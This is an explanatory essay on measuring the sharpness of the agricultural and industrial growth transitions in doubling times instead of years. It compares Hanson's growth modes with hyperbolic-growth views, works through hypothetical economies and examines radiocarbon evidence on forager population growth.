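# Measuring how sharply economic growth changed: counting the farming, industrial and AI transitions in doublings instead of years

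## What growth modes and doubling times are

Economic growth is the rise over time in what an economy produces. World output, or gross world product, is the total production of everyone on Earth in a year. It can rise because there are more people or because each person produces more. For most of history, population growth accounted for nearly all of the increase.

Economic output has grown at very different speeds over the very long run. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, counts at least two marked accelerations in the last 10,000 years, the agricultural revolution and the industrial one. Neither was very sudden in calendar time, since the move to farming took millennia and the move to industry took centuries. But the economy before farming was hardly growing, so a few thousand years was short relative to its pace. One way to measure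 the sharpness of such a change is therefore to compare its length with the time the economy took to double in size before the change.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same proportion in equal periods of time. An economy that produces 100 units this year and grows by 3 per cent a year will produce 103 next year, 106.1 the year after and about 134 after ten years. The yearly increase rises from 3 units in the first year to about 4 in the eleventh, while the growth rate stays at 3 per cent. Output reaches 197 after 23 years and 203 after 24, so it doubles in a little over 23 years.

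The same economy then needs another 23 years to go from 200 to 400, and another 23 to reach 800. Its size drops out of the calculation. If output starts at Y₀ and grows at a rate g, then after t years it stands at Y₀ × e^(gt). It has doubled when e^(gT) = 2, which gives

T = ln 2 ÷ g = 0.693 ÷ g.

Y₀ has cancelled, and the doubling time T depends on the growth rate alone. A constant growth rate and a constant doubling time are two descriptions of one fact. At 3 per cent a year, 0.693 ÷ 0.03 gives 23 years. At 0.08 per cent a year, 0.693 ÷ 0.0008 gives 866 years, or about 900 in round figures. (The formula treats growth as continuous. If growth compounds once a year, 3 per cent gives 23.4 years instead of 23.1, a difference too small to matter.)

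No real economy grows at exactly the same rate every year, so a doubling time calculated from a single year's growth is the time output would take to double if that year's rate persisted. The International Monetary Fund's October 2026 forecast, as reported in Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026), put world growth at 3.5 per cent for 2025, 3.1 per cent for 2026 and 3.4 per cent for 2027. Those rates correspond to doubling times of 20, 22 and 20 years. Roodman's figures give a similar result over a longer period, with world output doubling between 2000 and 2019. A growth rate of 3 per cent and a doubling time of 23 years are fair round numbers for the present economy, though slightly slow.

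### Three growth modes

A growth mode is a long period in which output grows at a roughly constant rate, and so has a roughly constant doubling time. The idea that all of economic history consists of a few such modes comes from the economist Robin Hanson. He reasoned that economists already described particular periods as exponential growth, from the spread of humans before agriculture to the last half century of the world economy, so it seemed natural to string the periods together. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) works out the idea formally, and *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) presents it to general readers with rounded numbers.

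Over the roughly 2 million years in which our ancestors lived by hunting and gathering, their number rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million. That 400-fold rise is about 8.6 doublings, or one about every 230,000 years, which Hanson rounds to a quarter of a million. He uses population in place of output because for most of history people lived close to subsistence, so better ways of getting food led to more people rather than richer ones. Then, about 10,000 years ago, a few of those 4 million began to farm. The farming communities grew so fast that they soon made up most of humanity, and from then on output doubled about every 900 years. Here Hanson relies on estimates of world output by the economic historian J. Bradford DeLong, who derived the older figures from population. Within the last few centuries the doublings sped up until output was doubling about every 15 years.

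| Growth mode | Doubling time (Hanson's 2008 figures) | Growth rate this implies | Doublings while the mode lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | 0.0003% a year | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | 0.08% a year | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | 4.6% a year | 10 by 2008 |

The last column shows much of the appeal of counting in doublings. The foraging era lasted roughly ten thousand times as long as the industrial era has so far, but the two contain about the same number of doublings.

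Farming's doubling time is 60 times industry's, and Hanson puts foraging's at about 250 times farming's. The 15-year doubling time for industry is slightly out of date, because an economy growing at 3.1 per cent doubles in 22 years. That makes the speed-up from farming to the present nearer 40 times than 60. Transitions are measured in doubling times of the old mode, so the correction affects a guess about the next transition, in which today's economy is the old mode, but not the lengths of past ones.

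Hanson argues that an economy can keep to one growth rate for thousands of years because nearly all innovations, including fire, writing, computers and plastics, happen within a growth era and don't change its basic rate. Each one improves only a small part of the economy, and the economy has so many parts that their average should improve smoothly. Hanson finds relatively steady growth in the figures that the economic historian Angus Maddison compiled for 1950 to 2003, with little visible effect from any particular technology. The rate changes when, very rarely, a process appears that grows much faster than the rest of the economy and doesn't slow down as it becomes large, so that total growth rises to match it.

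Suppose an old economy grows by 0.08 per cent a year and a new sector inside it, at first 1 per cent of the total, grows by 4.6 per cent. Total growth is then about 0.13 per cent, too small a change to notice. The new sector needs about a hundred years to reach half of the total, and by then total growth is above 2.3 per cent. The old economy alone would take about 900 years to double. So if two sectors grow independently and one grows much faster, the switch is short compared with the old economy's doubling time. Real sectors help and hinder each other, and how much they do so affects how sudden the switch is.

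Hanson suggests that the fast sector did not appear earlier because a new mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology before it can work.

### The claim that the switches were short

Hanson's central claim, as he put it in 2008, is that each switch took "much less time than it had taken the previous regime to double". He said the agricultural switch took a few millennia and the industrial one a few centuries. He called each a singularity, meaning an overwhelming departure from earlier trends.

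The two lengths need different yardsticks. The move to farming interrupted an economy that doubled every quarter of a million years, so a switch of 3,000 years took about 1 per cent of one doubling time. The move to industry interrupted an economy that doubled every 900 years. If it lasted 200 years, then

200 ÷ 900 ≈ 0.22, whereas 200 ÷ 23 ≈ 8.7.

In 200 years, a farming economy left to itself would go through less than a quarter of a doubling and grow by about 17 per cent. An economy growing at today's rate of 3 per cent a year would go through almost nine doublings in the same period and become about 400 times as large.

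The time ratio is the quotient of the two durations, so it is only as accurate as the dates used to calculate it. "A few centuries" could mean 200 years or 400, and at 400 the ratio for industry rises to 0.44, which is less than one but hardly "much less". Even when the ratio is low, output may double several times before the switch is over, because growth speeds up during the switch, whereas the old economy would not have doubled once in the same time.

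Measuring transitions in doublings puts changes that ran at very different speeds on one scale, so we can compare the sharpness of the farming and industrial transitions without the slowness of the Stone Age settling the answer in advance. It also offers a way to guess at the future. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson has written that the transitions between modes resemble one another in "their degree of suddenness". If that is right, and if artificial intelligence were to cause another jump in the growth rate, we could use the past ratios to estimate how long the jump would take. The crudest estimate multiplies the industrial ratio of 0.22 by today's doubling time of 23 years, which gives about five years.

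Researchers who debate the speed of an AI-driven transition already measure it in doublings of output. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output completes a doubling within some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. This avoids arguments over which AI system counts as decisive. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has tested the definition against the historical record.

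The published version of Hanson's magazine article opens with his expectation of a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson wrote afterwards that this was a bit too bold, and that he had written in his last draft that such a break "may" follow and would be "just as dramatic" as the earlier two.

### What scholars dispute

Both the modes and the numbers are disputed. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky treats it as undisputed that the period since the Industrial Revolution is by far the shortest of the three and has by far the fastest growth. The open question is whether a new mode began then or growth had been accelerating all along. In the second pattern, called hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises steadily with the size of the economy. Roodman fits a hyperbolic curve to output since 10,000 BCE, and on a suitable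 graph both revolutions look like what he calls "gentle undulations". If he is right, there may be no separate transitions to time.

The matter is hard to settle with the available data. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the main datasets in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, concluded that "we are in a state of significant ignorance about pre-modern growth rates". In a comment under Garfinkel's post, Roodman called the data "so bad" that elaborate statistics may add little to a verbal debate, and granted that growth may well have accelerated in episodes. The data are thinnest for the foraging era. Before 10,000 BCE, Hanson's series contains only two population estimates: about 10,000 people 2 million years ago, and about half a million at a date he set at 750,000 BCE. The steady doubling every quarter of a million years comes from joining those two points to the estimate for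 the first farmers.

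## How to define and compute the sharpness of a transition

People disagree about how sudden the past transitions were partly because the data are poor and partly because they use the same name for different measures. Someone who says that growth sped up within one doubling may mean the time ratio or the number of times output doubled while growth was speeding up. These two numbers can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same transition.

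### Three measures

Three measures of a transition's sharpness can be computed from five numbers: its length in years, the doubling times of the old and new modes, and output at the start and end.

Time ratio = length in years ÷ old doubling time

Doubling count = log₂ (output at the end ÷ output at the start)

Growth response = log₂ (old doubling time ÷ new doubling time) ÷ doubling count

The time ratio is the number of times the old economy would have doubled, at its old growth rate, in the time the transition took. Hanson's claims about this ratio for past transitions vary in strength. In *Flexible Law Wins*, on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that growth jumped "within a quarter of a previous doubling time". In a 2016 Fox Business interview, *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests About the Next*, he said only "within a previous doubling time". A transition with a ratio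 of 0.8 would fit the interview but contradict the blog post.

The doubling count shows how much the economy grew while its growth rate was changing. Output that rises eightfold has doubled three times, whether it took a decade or a millennium. The count uses only two levels of output, so moderate errors in them change it little. In a reply under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel recalled that as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent. An error of that size in one of the two levels moves the count by 0.2, and a factor-of-two error moves it by 1.

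The growth response is the number of times the growth rate doubled for each doubling of output. A speed-up of 8 is three doublings of the growth rate, and if output also doubled three times on the way, the response is 1. This measure makes a transition comparable with hyperbolic growth, because Roodman's equation for hyperbolic growth is, leaving out the random shocks that he adds,

growth rate = s × output^B,

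where s is a constant and B is the growth response at every moment. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate rises in proportion to output and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE, with a standard error of 0.05, so on his curve each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. A transition whose growth response is well above 0.55 is sharper than that long-run trend. One near 0.55 would not stand out from it.

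The May 2000 version of Hanson's paper lists how many times the doubling time halved between modes next to how many times output doubled, but it counts the doublings of output over a whole mode. Output doubled 7.6 times in the farming mode, and the doubling time then halved 7.2 times on the way to the industrial rate in Hanson's fitted curve. Dividing 7.2 by 7.6 gives 0.95, but this ratio is not the growth response of the industrial transition, because it spreads the speed-up over all the millennia of farming.

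All three measures are pure numbers, so none of them would change if a transition ran ten times as fast and both doubling times were a tenth as long.

### Two invented economies

In two hypothetical economies, growth speeds up over exactly 200 years. In both, the growth rate rises in a straight line until output doubles every 20 years, which is 3.5 per cent a year. The only difference is that before the transition, output doubled every 1,000 years in economy A and every 100 years in economy B.

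The arithmetic is easiest with growth expressed in doublings per year. Economy A begins at 1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.001 and ends at 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05. If growth rises in a straight line, it averages (0.001 + 0.05) ÷ 2 = 0.0255 doublings a year, so output doubles 5.1 times in 200 years. The speed-up is 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50, or 5.6 doublings of the growth rate. The growth response is therefore 5.6 ÷ 5.1 = 1.1. Economy B averages 0.03 doublings a year, so its output doubles 6 times, but its speed-up is only 5, or 2.3 doublings of the growth rate.

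| | Economy A | Economy B |
|---|---|---|
| Old doubling time | 1,000 years | 100 years |
| New doubling time | 20 years | 20 years |
| Length of transition | 200 years | 200 years |
| Time ratio | 0.2 | 2 |
| Doubling count | 5.1 | 6 |
| Growth response | 1.1 | 0.4 |

By the time ratio, the same two centuries were abrupt in A and gradual in B. Without a transition, A would have grown by 15 per cent in that time and B would have quadrupled. The doubling counts are almost alike because most of the doublings come from the fast years near the end, which both economies share. The count therefore depends mainly on the length of the transition and the new doubling time. The old growth rate adds 0.1 to A's count and 1 to B's.

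For a straight-line rise the two measures are tied together by

doubling count = time ratio × (1 + speed-up) ÷ 2.

With a speed-up of 5 the count is 3 times the ratio, and with a speed-up of 50 it is 25.5 times the ratio, so the choice between them matters more when the jump in growth is bigger. Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum contains an extreme case. If the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, he wrote, the economy would double annually within three years of the first noticeable change, and within two more years it might grow a million-fold. Those five years are a third of the 15-year doubling time he assumes for the old mode, and a million-fold increase is 20 doublings, so the forecast could fairly be described as either "a third of a doubling" or "more than 20 doublings".

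The growth response is an average over the whole transition, and it can vary widely along the way. During A's first century the growth rate doubles 4.7 times while output doubles 1.3 times, a response of 3.5. During the second century the growth rate doubles once while output doubles 3.8 times, a response of less than 0.3. The average of 1.1 therefore depends a good deal on the date chosen for the start of the transition.

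### Total output or output per person

Economists often judge growth by output per person, which is closer than total output to how well people live. But its doubling time is a useless divisor for a transition out of a pre-industrial economy. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, find that the trend growth of British output per person was zero before the 1660s. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, find that English productivity did not grow before 1600. If output per person isn't growing, its doubling time is infinite, and the time ratio of any transition out of that state is zero, whether the transition lasted 20 years or 2,000.

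A small positive growth rate is no better. At 0.01 per cent a year, output per person doubles in about 6,900 years, so a 200-year transition has a time ratio of 0.03. At 0.001 per cent, the ratio is 0.003. The available data can't distinguish these two rates, but their time ratios differ tenfold. As the rate approaches zero, the speed-up and the growth response both grow without limit.

Total output avoids this problem because pre-industrial economies did grow, mostly by feeding more people. Population alone would be an adequate measure for that era but not for the present one because, as Hanson notes, wealth has risen faster than population in the last century or so. By Roodman's figures, world population is growing at about 1 per cent a year, which doubles it in 69 years, while output doubles in about 20. Counting only people would put the speed-up since farming at about 13-fold instead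 of 40-fold or more.

Total output can be misleading after a plague. A population recovering from an epidemic grows quickly for a few generations, and total output grows with it, although no new growth mode has begun. Plagues also affect output per person. Bouscasse and colleagues had to account for their effect on English real wages before they could estimate productivity.

### Where the transition starts and ends

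Measuring the length of a transition requires a start date and an end date, and neither is marked in the data. One rule is to start at the first visible departure from the old growth rate. Hanson used this rule in his 2008 forecast, counting from "a noticeable departure from typical fluctuations". But someone has to choose the threshold for what counts as noticeable.

Economists who study modern countries use explicit thresholds. *Growth Accelerations* (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2004) required growth to rise by two percentage points for at least eight years, and found more than 80 such accelerations. SUERF's *A new approach for identifying growth accelerations* points out that this rule therefore finds no acceleration in India since the early 1990s, despite the country's impressive growth. A two-point threshold would also miss the farming transition, since farming economies never grew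 at more than a small fraction of 1 per cent a year for long.

It is safer to use a threshold that scales with the change, for example by starting when growth has made 10 per cent of its rise and ending when it has made 90 per cent. This drops the slow tails, where noise distorts the measurement most. The speed-up and the number of doublings must then both be measured between these two marks. In economy A, growth at the 10 per cent mark is already 5.9 times the old rate, so a large part of the speed-up happens before the measured period starts. Measured between the marks, A's growth response is 0.7. Dividing the full speed-up by the shortened doubling count gives 1.4, which is misleading because the two numbers cover different periods.

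Ending the transition at peak growth gives a single identifiable date, but growth can overshoot the rate at which it later settles. According to the blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, which uses estimates by DeLong, world output doubled in the 15 years to 1975 and then took 20 years to double again. A boom or a recovery may contribute as much to a peak as the new growth mode does, so anyone who ends the transition at the peak must decide whether the new doubling time is 15 or 20 years.

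Hanson's 2000 paper dates a transition to the moment when the new mode's contribution to output overtakes the old one's. That date doesn't show how long the transition took. He represents suddenness with the CES exponent, the parameter in his fitted curve that sets how sharply one mode replaces another.

Mistakes at the two ends have different effects, as economy A shows.

| Dating of economy A | Length | Time ratio | Doubling count | Growth response |
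|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dates | 200 years | 0.20 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| From 10 to 90 per cent of the rise | 160 years | 0.16 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Start 40 years too early | 240 years | 0.24 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| End 40 years too late | 240 years | 0.24 | 7.1 | 0.8 |

Forty extra years raise the time ratio by the same amount whether they fall at the slow end or the fast end of the transition. They add two doublings at the fast end but almost none at the slow end.

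The list of doublings in *Hyperbolic growth* also shows that a wrong start date mainly distorts the time ratio, while a wrong end date mainly distorts the doubling count. World output doubled five times in the 390 years from 1570 to 1960. Starting in 1765 halves the period but still leaves four doublings. Stopping in 1900 shortens the period by only 15 per cent but leaves three.

### Why the start is visible only in hindsight

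Economy A's growth rate rises by only 0.017 percentage points a year. Harvests, wars and epidemics changed growth in real pre-industrial economies by far more than that. Suppose these shocks are independent from year to year and have a standard deviation of one percentage point. Average growth over n years then has a standard error of 1 ÷ √n percentage points.

A chronicler with perfect annual statistics who knew the old growth rate exactly would wait about 38 years for average growth to stand two standard errors above it. In the first n years of the transition, average growth exceeds the old rate by 0.0085 × n points. If yearly fluctuations are one point, two standard errors are 2 ÷ √n points. The two are equal after about 38 years, when the economy is growing at 0.7 per cent a year, ten times the old rate. If yearly fluctuations are three points, the wait is about 80 years.

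Even this understates the difficulty, because the chronicler would also have to know in which year to start averaging. Anyone who tries every possible starting year will find many runs of good decades that did not lead to lasting faster growth.

Better statistics would shorten the wait to identify a transition but couldn't remove it. A transition is a move to a new growth rate, and whether a rise in growth was the start of one depends on what happened later. Forty years of good growth might be a recovery. One commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* discounts the growth around 1350 as recovery from disasters. The same commenter compares the acceleration around 1700 to United States output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7. An observer would accept that a faster growth mode might be starting only at the end of the 7-year doubling, 22 years in.

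For the same reason, mixing two kinds of start date is a mistake. If historians date a past transition from its true beginning, and a forecaster dates the next one from the first noticeable change, the forecast omits the years when the change was under way but not yet noticeable. In economy A, that would be 38 of the 200 years.

Another commenter, under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, prefers comparing averages over whole doublings to running regressions on yearly growth, because the regressions are very sensitive to noise. Like this method, Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff needs no start date. Averaging works well late in a transition, when a doubling takes a few decades, but early doublings are too long to show when growth sped up. In the *Hyperbolic growth* list, the doubling that ended in 1570 took about 600 years, and an acceleration could have begun at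 any point in it.

Hindsight narrows the range of dates for a transition but doesn't settle them. Bouscasse and colleagues' published estimate is that English productivity grew by 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5 per cent afterwards. The abstract of an earlier version, quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gave 4 per cent a decade until 1810 and then a rapid acceleration. The March 2023 version (Bouscasse and colleagues, 2023) gave 3 per cent a decade until 1760 and 6 per cent from 1770. Growth begins in 1600 in all three versions, but the date of the later acceleration varies by about 40 years.

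Other researchers choose other dates. Crafts and Mills find two accelerations in British output per person, one before the Industrial Revolution and one after it. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) argues that productivity rises by steady amounts instead of steady percentages, and finds that the amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Moving the start of the industrial transition from 1830 to 1600 makes it 230 years longer.

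### Whose doubling time to divide by

An analyst can get the divisor of the time ratio wrong even after choosing the right mode. Suppose the analyst dates the start of economy A's transition 20 years late, because noise hid the early rise, and takes that year's growth as the old rate. Growth has by then risen from 0.001 to 0.0059 doublings a year, so the old doubling time appears to be 169 years instead of 1,000. Dividing the remaining 180 years of the transition by 169 gives a time ratio of 1.06, about five times the true value, which makes an abrupt transition look gradual. The old rate should come from a period well before any plausible start.

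That requires measuring output further back, where the data are worst. Suppose output appears to have doubled over the 1,000 years before a transition. If true output in the first year was 50 per cent higher than estimated, output rose by only a third and the old doubling time was about 2,400 years. If it was a third lower, output tripled and the doubling time was about 630 years. The time ratio of a 200-year transition could therefore be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.32. The transition counts as short throughout that range, but the data are too uncertain to justify quoting the ratio to two decimal places.

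The length and the doubling time must also belong to the same territory. Suppose economy B is one advanced country in a world that otherwise resembles economy A. Its transition lasted 200 years, or two of its own doubling times. Dividing 200 years by the world's doubling time of 1,000 years gives 0.2, which makes it look as if the country grew straight out of stagnation, when its growth had already been fast for generations.

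World figures have the opposite problem, because regions don't change at the same time. In his comment on Garfinkel's review, Roodman singles out the radiocarbon research that the review gathers, which suggests that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions. If ten regions each have an old doubling time of 1,000 years, take 200 years to change, and start at 100-year intervals, the last finishes 1,100 years after the first starts. The time ratio is then 1.1 for the world as a whole, although it is only 0.2 for each region.

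## Measuring the farming transition

Archaeologists can date the move to farming to within a few thousand years. The foragers' doubling time, which is the divisor in the time ratio, is far less certain, and the evidence can support figures from 1,700 to 230,000 years. These figures depend on guesses about population size, because nobody has a better basis for estimating world output in that period.

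### How scholars estimate output before 1500

Hanson took his output series from DeLong's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), which multiplies population by income per person. DeLong took the population figures from the economist Michael Kremer, whose figures come from a 1978 compilation by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones and, for three dates before 10,000 BCE, from estimates that Edward Deevey published in 1960. Hanson dismissed Deevey's figures as "speculations" and replaced them with the two population estimates he found in Hawks and colleagues (2000), who worked from genetic evidence. Hawks and colleagues wrote that they could not reject exponential growth from 2 million years ago to the start of farming, which is a weaker claim than that growth was exponential.

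Income is harder to estimate, because the world estimates by Angus Maddison that DeLong relied on begin in 1820. DeLong noticed that between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 prices. He assumed that the same relation held earlier and used it to estimate income from population growth. This gives an income of about $340 a year at zero population growth. Growth of 0.07 per cent a year adds 0.07 × $1,165 = $82, for a total of $422, close to the $420 in DeLong's table for 3000 BCE.

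In his preferred series he also divides every income up to 1800 by nearly four, because about three-quarters of today's spending is on kinds of goods that did not exist then. This lowers them all in the same proportion, so it does not change any doubling time before 1800.

The series contains no measurements of world output before 1820. The population figures are scholars' estimates, and DeLong calculated the incomes from them. In a later introduction to the paper, Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014), he wrote that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air". He reasoned that people with plenty of food double their numbers about every generation, as European settlers in the Americas did. Because world population grew by only 0.07 per cent a year between 5000 BCE and 1345, most people must have lived close to subsistence. Skeletons support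 this conclusion, since men in pre-industrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 inches before farming and today.

An ancient historian argues in Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* that a good deal of historical evidence contradicts DeLong's assumptions about income. But these assumptions have little effect on the number of doublings. Between 10,000 and 3000 BCE, output doubles 2.1 times in DeLong's preferred series and 1.8 times in an alternative series with constant incomes. Even if DeLong missed a doubling of income per person between the first farmers and 1500, that would add one doubling to the seven or so in his figures.

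Errors in population estimates can matter more. DeLong found that the long-run estimates agreed closely but warned that this did not make them correct. They agree partly because they share sources. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for all his figures before 1500. DeLong noted one exception to the agreement, Blaxter's estimate for about 5000 BCE, which was eight times as high as the others. If Blaxter's estimate is right for that date and the others are right for the rest, population doubled every 1,500 years from 10,000 to 5000 BCE and then fell by two-thirds over the next 2,000 years.

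### How long the change took

Wild wheat and barley drop their seeds when ripe, while domesticated varieties hold them until harvest and so depend on people to sow them. Archaeobotanists, who study plant remains from excavations, trace domestication by the proportions of the two kinds, and many now think it took two or three thousand years in the Near East.

Population growth took longer to spread around the world. *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary to explain the forager population paradox* (Gurven and Davison, 2019) places the growth that came with domestication between 12,000 and 7,000 years ago, a span of 5,000 years. Farming could take nearly as long to become the main source of food in one region. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* dates the earliest crops in South Asia to about 8,500 years ago, at Mehrgarh in Pakistan. Food production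 became the main way of living in the fertile north by 4,000 years ago, and later in the south. Farmers spread into Europe from western Anatolia between about 7000 and 3000 BCE, according to *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*.

No one has measured when farmers came to outnumber foragers across the world. In Hanson's fitted curve, farming's contribution to output overtook foraging's at about 4800 BCE, but that date comes from the same population guesses. Regional models are better grounded. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* fits a model of two competing populations to radiocarbon dates from Denmark, Japan and Iberia. In all three places, foragers are noticeably harmed once there is roughly one farmer for every seven foragers. Their decline could therefore begin well before farmers were a majority.

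A reasonable middle estimate for the length of the farming transition is 5,000 years. A span of 3,000 years covers little more than domestication in one region, while 8,000 years covers the period from the first domestication to when farming fed most people in northern India. Some scholars doubt that a single length makes sense. A footnote in *Climate change, sea level rise, and the agricultural revolution* (2026) cites David Graeber and David Wengrow, who stress that different populations adopted, and sometimes abandoned, parts of the farming way of life at different times.

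These dates describe how people got their food, but a transition here means a change in the growth rate. The growth rates below come from the population figures in DeLong's table.

| Period | Population (millions) | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000–25,000 BCE | 1 to 3.3 | 0.0004% | 158,000 years |
| 25,000–10,000 BCE | 3.3 to 4 | 0.001% | 58,000 years |
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 0.004% | 15,500 years |
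| 5000–4000 BCE | 5 to 7 | 0.03% | 2,100 years |
| 4000–3000 BCE | 7 to 14 | 0.07% | 1,000 years |
| 3000–1000 BCE | 14 to 50 | 0.06% | 1,100 years |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 570 years |
| 1–1000 CE | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 CE | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 730 years |

On these figures, the first 5,000 years of farming barely raised world growth, which then reached the farming rate within a millennium or two. Measured from 10 to 90 per cent of the rise, the transition lasted about 2,000 years. Two recent analyses of world population disagree about whether growth sped up at all. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) finds that growth became about 4.5 times faster after roughly 5500 BCE. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) finds steady growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, with population multiplying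 by 2.7 every 2,800 years, or doubling every 1,940 years. At that pace the population grew twelvefold over those seven millennia, compared with 3.5-fold in DeLong's table. The size of the disagreement suggests that the sudden rise in growth after 5000 BCE may come from the choice of dataset, so the archaeological dates are a safer guide to how long the transition took.

### How long foragers took to double

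With Hanson's foraging doubling time of about 230,000 years, a transition of 5,000 years has a time ratio of 0.02.

The population counts have little effect on this result. If 100,000 people were alive at the start instead of 10,000, the doubling time rises only to about 376,000 years. The starting date has far more effect. Hanson begins with ancestors who lived long before our species. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015) point out in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* that fossils suggest anatomically modern humans evolved about 200,000 years ago, and genetic studies suggest they lived in small, isolated groups in Africa, close to extinction, for the next 100,000 years. If 10,000 people were alive 200,000 years ago, the doubling time is about 23,000 years and the time ratio is 0.2.

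Either way, the calculation uses only two points, so it gives the average growth rate for the whole era. The forager population may have grown faster or slower just before farming. Deevey's figure of 3.3 million people in 25,000 BCE and McEvedy and Jones's figure of 4 million in 10,000 BCE imply a doubling time of 58,000 years, which would make the ratio 0.09. But the difference between those populations is too small to detect that long ago, so the doubling time could easily be 20,000 years or infinite.

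In all of these cases, the transition was shorter than the doubling time before it. This would be wrong only if forager populations grew much faster than the long averages imply, as some archaeologists think they did.

### The radiocarbon evidence

Living things absorb radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so laboratories can date charcoal, bone and seeds from excavations. Because more people leave more of this material behind, the number of dated samples from each century can serve as a rough index of population.

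Zahid and colleagues applied this method to 7,900 samples from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging throughout the period they studied. Each measurement gives probabilities for a range of calendar dates. They added up these probabilities, corrected for the fact that older material is more likely to have perished, and fitted an exponential curve to the period from 13,000 to 6,000 years ago. The estimated population growth rate was 0.041 ± 0.003 per cent a year, or 0.053 per cent without the correction.

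They then compared this rate with published rates for other places. European societies that were farming or turning to farming had grown at about the same rate, and so had populations in Australia and in North America as a whole. Zahid and colleagues concluded that about 0.04 per cent a year was the normal long-run rate for most of the last 12,000 years, and that farming did not raise it. They suggested that climate or human biology had determined the rate.

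At 0.04 per cent a year, population doubles about every 1,700 years, so a 5,000-year transition lasts almost three doubling times. The speed-up is also smaller, because going from a doubling every 1,700 years to one every 900 less than doubles the growth rate. The table below shows the effect of each estimate of the foragers' doubling time. The last column gives the growth response of a 5,000-year transition, assuming that growth rose in a straight line to a farming rate of one doubling every 900 years.

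| Foragers' doubling time | Time ratio, 3,000-year transition | Time ratio, 5,000 years | Time ratio, 8,000 years | Growth response, 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230,000 years | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 2.9 |
| 23,000 years | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 1.6 |
| 1,700 years | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 0.2 |

With a growth response of 0.2, farming would be a gentler acceleration than Roodman's long-run curve, which has a response of 0.55. With either of the other two responses, it would be much sharper than that curve.

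Other researchers have accepted the finding. Bettinger (2016), in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, a commentary in the same journal, called it compelling. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, a review, reports that early farmers in the Fertile Crescent grew at much the same rate as foragers in western North America, and that farming's explosive potential is hard to detect before the middle of the last 12,000 years. Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) describes work by Brian Codding and Elic Weitzel, who used more than 3,500 radiocarbon dates and found that the population of eastern North America nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago, whereas people domesticated plants there only about 5,000 years ago.

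Still, the result is weaker evidence against a farming transition than it looks, because a growth rate averaged over 10,000 years can hide a speed-up within that period. Zahid and colleagues checked their rate against an independent set of world population estimates, an earlier edition of the HYDE database, and got an average of 0.043 per cent a year from 12,000 to 2,000 years ago. The population figures in DeLong's table also average close to 0.04 per cent a year between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, although growth was about sixteen times as fast in the second half of that period as in the first.

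The rate also can't have held for long before the period Zahid and colleagues studied. They calculate that a world population of 1 billion in 1800, projected backwards at 0.04 per cent a year, shrinks to a few individuals about 50,000 years ago. They think the real population was larger then and probably fell during the coldest part of the last ice age. So foragers' growth was much slower, or negative, before the climate warmed and steadied about 11,700 years ago. If it then jumped to 0.04 per cent, the transition was still abrupt compared with the ice-age doubling time, but farming didn't cause it. The time ratio for farming would be large only because another change had already raised foragers' growth rate.

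Estimating population from the material people left behind is also doubtful. *p3k14c, a synthetic global database of archaeological radiocarbon dates* describes the link between population and organic waste as robust but sublinear, meaning that twice as many people leave less than twice as much. If doubling the population leaves 1.7 times the material, growth of 0.04 per cent in the dates corresponds to growth of about 0.05 per cent in people. The bigger risk is that farmers and foragers leave different amounts of datable material per person, which would distort the comparison during the shift from foraging to farming.

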